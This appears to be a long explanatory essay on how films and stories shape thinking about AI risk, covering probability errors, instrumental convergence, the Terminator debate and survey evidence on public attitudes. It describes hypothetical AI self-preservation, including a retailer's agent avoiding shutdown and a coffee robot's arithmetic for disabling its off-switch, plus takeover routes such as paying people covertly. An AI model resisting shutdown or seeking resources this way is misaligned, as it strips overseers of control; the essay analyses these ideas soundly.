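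Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. The invasion presumably supplied a reason for the break, as events in a story's plot do. None of these experiments was about AI, but they tested such basic judgements that there is no obvious reason AI would be an exception.

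People who reject the plot of *The Terminator* can also underestimate the risk of AI if they treat that plot as the only route to disaster. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes, each with a 1 percent chance, so the total risk is 10 percent. If the film's plot is one of them and proves impossible, the other nine still add up to 9 percent, or about 9.1 percent after rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100 percent.

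People generally find combined probabilities hard to judge. If seven independent events each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52 percent, and people tend to guess too low. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all seven happen is only 48 percent, and people tend to guess too high. A detailed reassurance can therefore mislead as easily as a detailed prophecy. If the claim that AI is safe depends on A, B, C, D and E all being true, then, like the film's plot, it fails if any one of them is false.

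Both sums use invented figures, and the second works only if the routes are separate. If a critic showed that no machine could plan better than a person, many of the ten routes might fail together. Critics should therefore challenge such shared assumptions, as some do, rather than killer robots. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, complains that the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on too many contingencies. This applies the first sum to the argument of those who warn of disaster. They can answer that many different events would lead to the same end, but they then have to show that these events are alternatives, not steps that must all happen.

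Vivid plots can also misdirect money. In 2005 the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised the American government for guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. A spending limit on the retailer's agent is more like those emergency services, because it would help against many failures that nobody has imagined.

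### Danger without hatred, consciousness or a body

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the non-profit complains about headlines that warn of a robot uprising above a picture of an armed robot. It finds three misconceptions in them, that the danger depends on machines being conscious, evil or robots. The argument for danger can do without all three:

1. A machine pursues a goal, which here means only that it selects actions that tend to bring about some result.
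2. Whatever the goal, it usually helps to stay in operation and to have more money, computing power and access. The thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means is called instrumental convergence.
3. People need some of the same resources, and they can switch the machine off. The machine's pursuit of its goal may therefore bring it into conflict with them.

If the machine is capable enough, people could lose. The retailer's agent went through all three steps on a small scale when it harmed the company by avoiding the shutdown, but it wasn't capable of much more.

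The institute answers the usual objection to the first step, that machines can't really want anything, with the example of a heat-seeking missile. The missile behaves as if it had the goal of hitting its target, and it is just as dangerous to that target whether or not it has desires. Likewise, a driverless car hurts a pedestrian just as much whether or not the car is conscious. A better objection is that a program that answers one question and stops may have no lasting goal. That is a good reason to worry less about such programs, but companies build agents to keep working towards a result.

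In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, object for a different reason. They argue that intelligence is only a means, so it will serve whatever goals people set. This assumes people can set the goals they intend, but the retailer set its goal itself and still chose badly. And since nobody writes down the rules a language model follows, training might produce a goal nobody chose.

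They object mainly to the second step, because animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered them the same year in a public discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In his reply, as reproduced by the French site Parlons Futur, the robot has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct, but it still has a reason to prevent a shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

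Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the coffee, and p is the chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 − c if it disables the switch and loses c points for doing so. It therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever c is smaller than p. If p is 5 percent and there is no penalty, disabling the switch raises its expected score from 0.95 to 1. If its designers add a penalty of 0.1 points, it leaves the switch alone unless p is above 10 percent.

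Russell called his point "a simple mathematical observation", and within the example he is right. But the example assumes that the robot knows about the switch, can reach it and compares its options in this way. A trained system might do none of these things. LeCun's general answer was that engineers would add safeguards and correct them if the machine behaved badly. The disagreement is mostly about engineering. A large enough penalty for disabling the switch solves the coffee robot's problem, but the designers would also have to anticipate that the robot could talk someone into leaving the switch alone. LeCun expects designers to have time to learn from their mistakes, while Russell fears that they might not get a second attempt with a very capable machine.

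The Future of Life Institute compares people to ants in a valley that is about to be dammed. The dam's builder has nothing against ants, but the water will still cover their anthill. Unlike ants, though, people can bargain, sue and unplug machines. A machine that needed human workers and power stations might gain more from cooperation than from conflict, as most companies do. This objection holds as long as people have something the machine needs and some way to punish it. The machine would not need a robot body to become less dependent on them. The institute argues that an internet connection could be enough, because a rich and clever program could pay people to do physical work without telling them what it was for.

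Whether a machine is malicious or indifferent affects what people should watch for. A malicious machine would seek people out to hurt them, while an indifferent one would harm them only when they were in its way, so someone who didn't hinder it might be quite safe. However, nobody could calm an indifferent machine with an apology, and it would show no hostility beforehand, so people looking for signs of hatred would miss the danger.

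### Is the danger like *The Terminator*?

Campaigners have often denied that their concerns resemble *The Terminator*. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that stories about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk because people found the stories ridiculous. Yudkowsky joked in 2018 that everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article. The press could turn mild statements into scares. When the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about making AI safe, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter remarkably even-handed and criticized CNET's and BBC News's headlines about it.

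A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, thinks the campaigners are wrong to deny that their concerns resemble *The Terminator*. Both the film and the case for concern start from the possibility that people will build an AI more powerful than themselves that does not share their goals. Skynet attacks to protect itself, which skluug calls instrumental convergence, rather than out of the spontaneous hatred that critics say real AI would not have. The writer argues that people who are told "it's nothing like *The Terminator*", and then that machines might kill everyone, will suspect evasion. Films can also help a serious cause. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, along with a real comet's collision with Jupiter, helped win support for tracking asteroids.

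skluug concedes that time travel is silly and that the war in the film is too even a fight. A superintelligence might win without one, in which case the danger would be worse than in the film. The essay also has a good example of how avoiding the film can distort an argument. A Vox article promised that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator* and described machines that gain influence by persuading people. Paul Christiano, the researcher whose scenario it was, replied that by influence he had also meant control of the military.

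The reading of Skynet is slightly less secure than skluug suggests. In instrumental convergence, survival is a means to some other goal, as it is for the coffee robot, but we never learn from the films what else Skynet wants. If it simply wants to live, it has the animal instinct that Zador and LeCun say machines lack. TNW's *A beginner’s guide to the AI apocalypse* (2019) instead says that the robots try to destroy humanity "because we accidentally told them to". Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) treats Skynet as the model of a machine that rebels and HAL as the model of one that obeys too well. Because the films fit all of these readings, they are a poor way to explain any one of them, though they may still get people to listen.

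Some sceptics say that people who warn about AI are picturing it as a person. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker writes that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that despots are products of natural selection in one species of primate, and that an intelligent system need not resemble them. He also told Big Think that the fear of takeover comes from the myths of Prometheus and Pandora. Zador and LeCun add that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is often counted among the sceptics, and the Future of Life Institute sympathises with him and other robotics pioneers who feel that the tabloids have demonised them.

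This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine would want to rule just because it was clever. But it doesn't address the coffee robot, whose only goal is coffee. Readers who discussed *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about the subject for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence, and judging by the quoted passages, they seem to be right. Pinker also accepts half of the argument he rejects. He writes, in a passage reproduced in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which gives no more reason to expect a machine to be kind than to expect it to seek power for its own sake.

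Pinker also pictures AI as humanlike. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes him as saying that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. This replaces one human character with another. Women and elephants also evolved, so neither tells us much about what training will produce.

### Paperclips and tentacles

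Some writers have tried to avoid this problem by using images that don't resemble a person. The best known is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It uses the whole planet to make them and kills everyone as a side effect. The example conveys indifference well because the goal is so mundane that readers are unlikely to suspect the machine of ambition or revenge.

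Picturing AI as a mere machine can also lead to errors, such as assuming that it must be stupid, like a runaway lawnmower that can't tell a foot from the grass. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mechanomorphism, the assumption that a machine will think in a stereotypically mechanical way. They think a capable AI would know exactly what its operators had meant and might still not act on it. The chess champion Garry Kasparov made a mechanomorphic mistake in 1989, when he said that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and in 1997 it beat him in a match. The program had no love of chess or flair, and found such moves by searching enormous numbers of positions.

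Brookings uses a similar image, a genie who ends poverty by eliminating the poor. The essay's real cases are share-trading programs and YouTube's recommendations. The literal genie is a fair picture of these systems, because they follow a number with no information about what people meant by it. It fits language models less well, since they can usually explain an instruction's purpose when asked. Richard Loosemore goes further in Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence Is Wrong*. He argues that if a machine knew its plan to destroy humanity came from a design fault but carried it out anyway, it would have contradicted itself so often before then that it would be too stupid to be dangerous. Peter McIntyre and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford disagree, because they think an AI is largely bound by its programming. Loosemore seems to confuse knowing that a goal came from a fault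 with no longer having the goal, but a smoker can know where her craving comes from and still light a cigarette without contradicting herself.

The paperclip story also gives the impression that a disaster requires someone to give an AI one absurd goal, and that the outcome will be either extinction or no harm at all. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, a technology think tank, doubts that this is a good place to start. He thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. He may be right, and a company that planned only for extinction would be badly prepared for smaller, more ordinary accidents.

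The shoggoth is a more recent image, popular among people who work with language models. It is a huge tentacled creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, usually drawn holding up a small smiling mask. The creature stands for the model after it has learned to predict text, and the mask for the polite assistant that further training produces. The drawing is a useful reminder that developers added the friendly manner. But it also suggests that the mask hides a single, monstrous true self. A text predictor can produce a saint's speech as well as a murderer's, and neither is more real than the other. The image also draws on a human story, since Lovecraft's shoggoths are slaves who rebel against their makers, much like Čapek's robots.

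### When imagining a person works

Yudkowsky's 2006 warning was about every mind that anyone could build. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so they aren't choosing from that range at random. To continue an angry letter convincingly, a model has to capture how angry people write, so asking what a person would write is often a good way to predict the model's answer.

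People who picture a chatbot as a person can predict its behavior correctly and still be wrong about the cause. Scientific American reports two studies in which chatbots behaved as people might. Catherine Clarke and Murray Shanahan gave a chatbot the beginning of a story and asked it to continue. Crude instructions led to flat prose and more refined ones to more literary prose, as one might expect from a human writer given a better brief. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that when users expected a chatbot to be manipulative, a hostile feedback loop could develop in which it behaved as they expected. People often react to suspicion in the same way, but the chatbot did not need to feel hurt to do so. A suspicious user presumably writes suspicious messages, and a program that continues text will tend to continue them in the same tone.

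Human text also weakens the argument from evolution. Zador and LeCun are right that AI systems never had to struggle for survival, but the people who wrote the training text inherited a fear of death and often wrote about it. A model could reproduce that pattern without having any instinct of its own. Experiments are needed to test whether a model learns human characters well enough to act like them. If it does, it might also imitate Pinker's alpha male.

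Picturing an AI system as a person is least reliable where its situation differs most from a person's. Unlike an employee, it can run as a thousand copies at once and may have learned its job from millions of automatically scored attempts. If an engineer asks the retailer's agent whether it minds a shutdown, it may well answer "not at all", because a good employee would. That answer only shows how the agent talks about shutdowns. To find out whether it will move its work to another server, the engineer would have to schedule a shutdown and check where the program is running afterwards.

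## Do films change what the public expects of AI?

Films have given many people the words and pictures they use to talk about AI. It is much less clear that films have changed what people believe AI will do. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. The differences are mostly small, and some appear only in particular groups.

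### How a film might change a belief

Cultivation theory holds that years of repeated exposure to media shift people's beliefs towards what the media commonly show, even if no single programme persuades them. George Gerbner and Larry Gross, who developed the theory in the 1970s, studied violence on American television. Violent crime was far more common on screen than in most viewers' lives, and they expected people who watched for hours a day to overestimate how common it was. Later researchers applied the theory to separate genres. On this view, someone who watches a great deal of science fiction might gradually come to think that clever machines normally rebel.

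Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Psychologists think it makes the story's claims more persuasive. A viewer who is anxious about whether the astronaut in *2001* will get back into his ship has little attention left to ask whether a computer would really lock him out. Transportation could have this effect in a single evening, whereas cultivation takes years.

People also use films as shorthand. Vicsek and Pinter describe a 2008 study in which Hughes and Kitzinger listened to British focus groups discuss new technologies. The participants used fiction more as an illustration or metaphor than as a source of facts. Someone can say "like Skynet" to explain an idea quickly without believing what the film depicts.

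If cultivation works, heavy viewers should hold different beliefs from light viewers, and if transportation works, the most absorbed viewers should differ most. A film can serve as shorthand without either difference, even among people who haven't seen it.

### What comes to mind first

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 Hungarian students, 30 in 2021 and 2022 and another 30 in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had become popular. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Even so, 50 of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting, including at least 35 of the 45 who had not said they liked it.

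The students described very bad futures at length, including wars against robots, dictatorships run by machines, and people with nothing left to do. About a third used a film to help describe them, and one answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly shorter and vaguer. Healthcare would improve, or robots would wash the dishes, and one student started with robot vacuum cleaners and went on to imagine a house that obeys spoken commands. Hardly anyone could name a film that showed a good future. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

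Few of the students treated films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most of the rest said it exaggerated something true. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more hopeful about AI. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

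The interviews are good evidence that films give people a vocabulary for talking about AI, including people who avoid them, but weaker evidence that films caused the imagination gap. One student pointed out that a bad future has more dramatic potential than a happy one. If so, people might find a happy future for farming or public transport just as hard to describe, but the study did not compare AI with other topics. It also covered only university students in one city.

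Films come up much less often when people answer one short question. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Another 13 percent mentioned a danger, 11 percent mentioned science fiction, and 9 percent mentioned a benefit. Only 35 people, fewer than 2 percent, named the Terminator or Skynet, and 56 people, about 3 percent, wrote about machines taking over or the end of the world. Many answers were a single word, so more people might have mentioned a film if they had talked for nearly an hour, as the students did.

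Robots are the most common first association in other surveys too. In spring 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans to describe AI in one word, and 37 percent chose "robot", "android" or something similar (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). When asked for examples of AI, Polish respondents in *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car.

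Nader and colleagues asked separately whether people thought of AI as having a body. Only 16 percent said they tended to think of it as embodied, 19 percent thought of it as having no body, and 51 percent said it depended on the context. Many people who answer "robot" evidently know that AI can also be a program on a server, so the first picture in someone's head is a poor guide to what they would say after a moment's thought.

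Films are also only one of the places where people learn about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study involving researchers from Google and the polling firm Ipsos, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Forty percent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, compared with 45 percent from social media, 42 percent from television reports and 13 percent from using products that contained it. People may misremember where they picked up an idea, though, and a joke about Skynet on social media would count as social media even though the idea came from a film.

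### Do heavy viewers believe different things?

If films shape beliefs about AI, people who watch more science fiction should hold different beliefs from those who watch less. But the two groups could also differ because viewers choose what they watch. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are keen on technology, and that films have no effect on anyone. Of the 500 enthusiasts, 60 percent watch a lot of science fiction and 70 percent support AI. Of the other 500, 20 percent watch a lot and 40 percent support AI. Then 250 of the 400 heavy viewers support AI, or 62.5 percent, compared with 300 of the 600 light viewers, or 50 percent. Support is 12.5 points higher among heavy viewers only because more of them are enthusiasts.

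Researchers reduce this problem by comparing people who are similar in traits such as age, education and politics. But they can only match people on traits they have measured, and they rarely measure a lifelong love of gadgets.

An online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 shows how hard such results are to interpret. It covered attitudes to mind uploading, the copying of minds into computers that Moravec and Kurzweil look forward to. Support was about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale for each step up in science fiction viewing, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, after adjusting for other differences between respondents. Viewing did not directly predict whether people thought uploading was likely. People who felt more immersed in science fiction thought uploading slightly more likely, but they were no more in favour of it.

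Many stories about uploading are frightening. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man imprisons uploaded minds and uses them as servants. If such stories affect viewers at all, they might increase support, because even a frightening film shows the technology working. But people who already like the idea of uploading might also choose to watch films about it, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right. The measure of absorption also partly measured how much science fiction people watched, because those who rarely watched it automatically scored zero. Following news about science and technology predicted both support and belief more strongly than either measure of science fiction.

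Brewer and colleagues had a better design, because they questioned 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later and looked at how each person's support for AI had changed. This removes part of the self-selection problem, since it compares people who started with the same opinion. Viewing science fiction predicted no overall change in support. It also did not predict support in the first interview, or whether people thought of AI as a danger or a benefit. Following technology news did predict a change, with people who followed it nearly every day moving about 0.3 points further in favour of AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who rarely followed it.

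Science fiction mattered only in combination with other habits. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' model predicts, on the same scale.

| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| **Never follows technology news** | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| **Regularly follows it** | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| **Never talks about technology** | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| **Regularly talks about it** | 2.48 | 1.77 |

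Fans who followed the news became more favourable to AI, while those who often talked about technology became less so. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly positive news may have made menacing films seem exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because menacing machines are more fun to talk about than helpful ones.

The explanation for news is stronger than the one for conversation, because the researchers had predicted the news pattern for much the same reason. They hadn't predicted a direction for conversation, and explained that pattern after seeing the result. All the combinations together explained less than one extra percentage point of the differences in support. The two patterns also tend to offset each other, since people who follow technology news presumably often talk about it. Among people who do both nearly every day, the published coefficients imply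 that a daily viewer of science fiction is only about 0.2 points less supportive than someone who hardly watches any.

Whether people believe what they watch may matter more than how much they watch. Nader and colleagues found that people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They then compared 455 people who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically with 175 who did not. Of those who took a side, 42 percent of the first group thought they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, compared with 15 percent of the second. The first group was also more optimistic about the future of AI and less likely to say AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance.

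The study reports that the first group was nearly four times more likely to imagine such a relationship, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the percentages differ by a factor of less than three. The result for takeover is weaker still, with 24 percent of the first group thinking AI could take over the world, against 19 percent of the second. The study reports this difference as statistically significant, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two groups this small. The influence may also run the other way, since someone who already thinks a machine could be good company will probably find *Her* more realistic than someone who finds the idea absurd.

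All these surveys rely on people's own reports of what they watch, and they group very different films together. Someone who often watches *WALL-E* may get the same score as someone who watches *The Terminator* equally often. If one film makes people more hopeful about AI and another makes them more afraid, the effects could cancel out in the average.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers also misses any influence that nearly everyone shares. In a 2016 CBS News survey that Kelley and colleagues cite, only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Some of that 19 percent will have picked up the plots from jokes and conversation, as the Hungarian student did. If films had given the whole country the same picture of a robot, a survey would show no difference between heavy and light viewers. A weak link between viewing and belief is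 therefore good evidence against a large extra effect on heavy viewers, but much weaker evidence that films have had no effect on the culture.

### What happens when researchers supply the image

Experiments avoid self-selection because the researchers decide who sees what. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published one in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority. It concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using popular culture to frighten people.

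Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series on a list of popular science fiction they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. On average, the first half was no more opposed to the weapons than the second, though it should have been if thinking about *The Terminator* makes people more hostile to them. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no general difference either.

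The exception was people who had seen a great many of the films. They opposed the weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. Self-selection might explain their general opposition, as in other cases, but it is harder to see how it would explain the effect of question order. Being reminded of the films seems to have changed devoted fans' answers, at least for the few minutes the survey lasted. When respondents explained their views in their own words, they wrote about tactical risks and whether a machine should decide to kill someone. Few mentioned science fiction.

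This experiment tested the effect of reminding people of films they might have seen long before. A film might have shaped someone's view of military robots years earlier, in which case a question about it would add nothing. Autonomous weapons are also easy to oppose without the influence of films, so there may have been little room for an effect.

Another experiment did find that pictures matter, depending on the words that go with them. Brewer and colleagues describe how Bingaman and others showed people either frightening images of AI, such as Skynet and the film villain Ultron, or friendly ones, such as helper robots. The accompanying text presented AI as either a source of progress or a danger out of control. Support for AI was highest among people who saw friendly images with hopeful text, and lowest among those who saw frightening images with alarming text. This suggests that when a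 news article carries a photograph of a Terminator, the picture's effect depends partly on the article's message. But the experiment measured opinions soon after people saw the material, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts.

The most direct test of whether a film changes expectations would be to randomly assign people to watch a whole film and then question them again months later, which neither experiment did. Even that test would measure only the effect of one more film on people who had already seen many.

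### Do frightening images dominate?

Audiences recall a mix of helpful and frightening portrayals of AI, although people often assume that the public has seen almost nothing but frightening ones. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind from entertainment, 53 percent of respondents chose helpful robots and 43 percent chose killer robots, with the option to choose both.

News coverage of AI has also been more positive than its critics suggest. Garvey and Maskal used software to measure the emotional tone of news about AI and, according to Kelley and colleagues, did not find the negative bias they were testing for. Brewer and colleagues read 114 stories published by large American newspapers and television channels between March and October 2020, and found that 55 percent presented AI as a source of progress and 33 percent as a danger out of control. Both studies cover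 news from before ChatGPT's release. Software that measures the tone of words would also miss images, so it would count an upbeat article as positive even if the photograph above it showed a metal skull.

In their own descriptions of AI, however, slightly more of Brewer and colleagues' respondents mentioned dangers than benefits. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to mention a danger, so films may not be the reason. People may instead give more weight to what could go wrong, as they do with aeroplanes and vaccines.

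*Scary Robots* surveyed the British public about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories. According to Kelley and colleagues' summary, a strong majority of these eight narratives caused more concern than excitement, even though half were supposed to be hopeful. For example, a story in which AI becomes the perfect companion can disturb someone who would rather have friends. But the survey described the stories to people and asked how they felt, so it measured reactions to the ideas and did not show that those feelings came from films.

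Feelings about AI also differ between countries. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, about 30 percent of people in Australia, Canada, France and the United States expressed worry when asked how they felt about AI, compared with 14 percent in South Korea, 11 percent in Nigeria and 9 percent in India. Hollywood films reach all these countries, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Income, experience with technology and local films may all contribute. The samples also came from online panels, which in Nigeria and India have a larger share of city dwellers than the general population, and Indian panelists are known for giving agreeable answers.

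Most people's overall judgement of AI is not fearful either. Across the eight countries, the most common view, held by 41 percent, was that AI would be good or bad for society depending on what happened. American surveys consistently find more concern than excitement, according to *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, but many people choose an equal mixture when offered that option.

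### Do they distract people from present harms?

A more serious complaint, made by several of the experts interviewed for XR Stories, is that frightening stories about superintelligence distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs. Vicsek and Pinter share some of this concern. The most vivid dangers their students imagined were a century or more away, and people tend to feel less pressure to act on distant threats. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

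In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI already does. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most convenient analysis afterwards. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased their worry about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms.

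These experiments are the best available evidence against the idea that one fear displaces another in a person's mind. They have limits, because a headline is much less absorbing than a film, and people can report worry on a questionnaire without giving anything up. Someone can rate two dangers as very serious, but a parliament with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also notes that the role of humanlike descriptions of AI still needs testing.

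The argument about institutions also has a weak step. In one version, talk of existential risk creates hype, hype attracts investment, and that investment draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. Attention to present harms could grow too, as more people use the systems that cause them.

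### Chatbots as a rival to films

Until about 2022, most people had never knowingly used an AI system that could hold a conversation, so films had little competition.

*Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* quotes a member of a focus group on medical AI who had probably first heard of AI through Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it to mean "a fantasy world". Since then, millions of people have asked a chatbot to rewrite a letter or explain a rash.

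In 2021 and 2022, several of the students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed said that their only contact with AI had been an assistant such as Siri, which they did not regard as real AI, and they relied mainly on science fiction to picture its future. A later group talked more about their own use of ChatGPT and image generators, and worried more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. The earlier students often assumed that AI would not make real art for a long time, if ever, but this assumption had largely disappeared by 2024. Some of the later students thought that using AI had shown them that films exaggerated, while others found the films more believable because AI already spoke so fluently.

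The comparisons people choose for AI have changed too. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the almost 11,800 usable answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a thief and a god.

They also measured how humanlike each answer was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as humanlike, but "AI is a library" does not. By this measure, the metaphors became 34 percent more humanlike over the period, and a similar measure of warmth rose by 41 percent. Different people answered each month, so the figures describe a change in the public as a whole rather than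 in particular individuals.

Old films are unlikely to explain a change that happened within sixteen months. Friendly chatbots are a more likely cause, although the study did not test this, and news or advertising may have contributed. If chatbots are the cause, they have made the public's picture of AI more human as well as less menacing. People who use AI every day may be more inclined to expect a colleague with feelings rather than a metal skeleton.

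People's metaphors, together with the measures of warmth, competence and human likeness, also accounted for about a fifth of the differences in how much they trusted AI. People who called it a thief trusted it less. "God" was among the metaphors that best predicted trust and willingness to use AI, so campaigners who use the word as a warning, as Hogarth did with "God-like AI", may reassure part of their audience. These are correlations, though, and people who already trust AI may choose flattering metaphors. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues cite, people who thought of crime as a virus were more likely to prefer rehabilitation to punishment than people who thought of it as a beast. This is some evidence that metaphors can shape opinions as well as express them, but the experiments were about crime rather than AI.

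*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' views of AI science and the people who do it did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more people used AI. Someone can find a chatbot warm and helpful and still distrust the company that makes it. Respondents were most concerned about unintended consequences.

Very little of this research concerns superintelligence. Most of the surveys and experiments cover AI in general, and the rest cover autonomous weapons, mind uploading or news headlines. A 2019 American survey, summarised by Nader and colleagues, came closer. It covered machines that could do almost all economically important tasks better than a typical person, which is close to AGI. On average, respondents gave such machines a 54 percent chance of arriving within ten years and expected them to do more harm than good, but their answers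 don't show whether they got these ideas from films.

Films may keep more of their influence over what people expect of superintelligence than over what they expect of chatbots. Anyone can use a chatbot and find that it has no face and makes mistakes, but people can't check their ideas about superintelligence this way. They may keep using fiction to picture it, or they may imagine a much cleverer chatbot. Researchers could survey people to find out which, asking each person to describe a chatbot and a superintelligence, and then whether they expect the superintelligence to have a body, a single mind and a wish to rule.

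## Have these images influenced researchers, companies and governments?

People who build, sell or regulate AI have mostly seen the same films as everyone else, and they often mention them. A mention alone proves little, because the film may have led to a decision, helped someone explain it, or been added afterwards to make it sound more interesting.

### How to judge a film's influence

Suppose the retailer in the invented case forbids its agent to rent servers. If nobody had thought of the danger until a company director described HAL's resistance to being disconnected, the film helped to cause the ban. If an engineer had already found the problem and mentioned HAL to help the board understand it, the film helped to explain the danger. If HAL came up only after the decision, when the press office announced the ban under the headline "No HAL here", the film affected only the publicity.

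To show that a film caused a decision, we need evidence that people would have decided differently, or later, without it. The best evidence is a record from the time, together with a detail in the decision that has no likely source other than the film. Memories are weaker evidence because people enjoy telling stories about films more than stories about committees. A film can also be a partial cause, for example by bringing a decision forward a year.

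### What researchers read and cite

For the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard asked 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They concluded that literature plays a part in what people research, why they enter the field, and how they form a community, explain their work, think about ethics and imagine future societies.

Some of the examples are modest. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes a network technology researcher who said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had not given his team its research ideas but had made them think about a "cooler" interface. If he remembered correctly, the novel led to a small design choice. Another researcher said that Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on their wish to become an expert in cognitive robotics. That is a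 much larger effect, but children who already like robots are also more likely to read robot stories, and an interview decades later can't establish whether the stories or the interest came first.

Some of the influential books were not about machines. One researcher, who works on computers that respond to emotion, credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of human behaviour. References to fiction, even decorative ones, may also affect who feels at home in the field. A major British AI centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them.

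Dillon warns that claims of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be wrong or less clear than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people often say he invented it in a story. Clarke's fiction did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at a national laboratory, trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that would haul things into space. This is one of the better examples of a story causing research, but the research was unrelated to AI.

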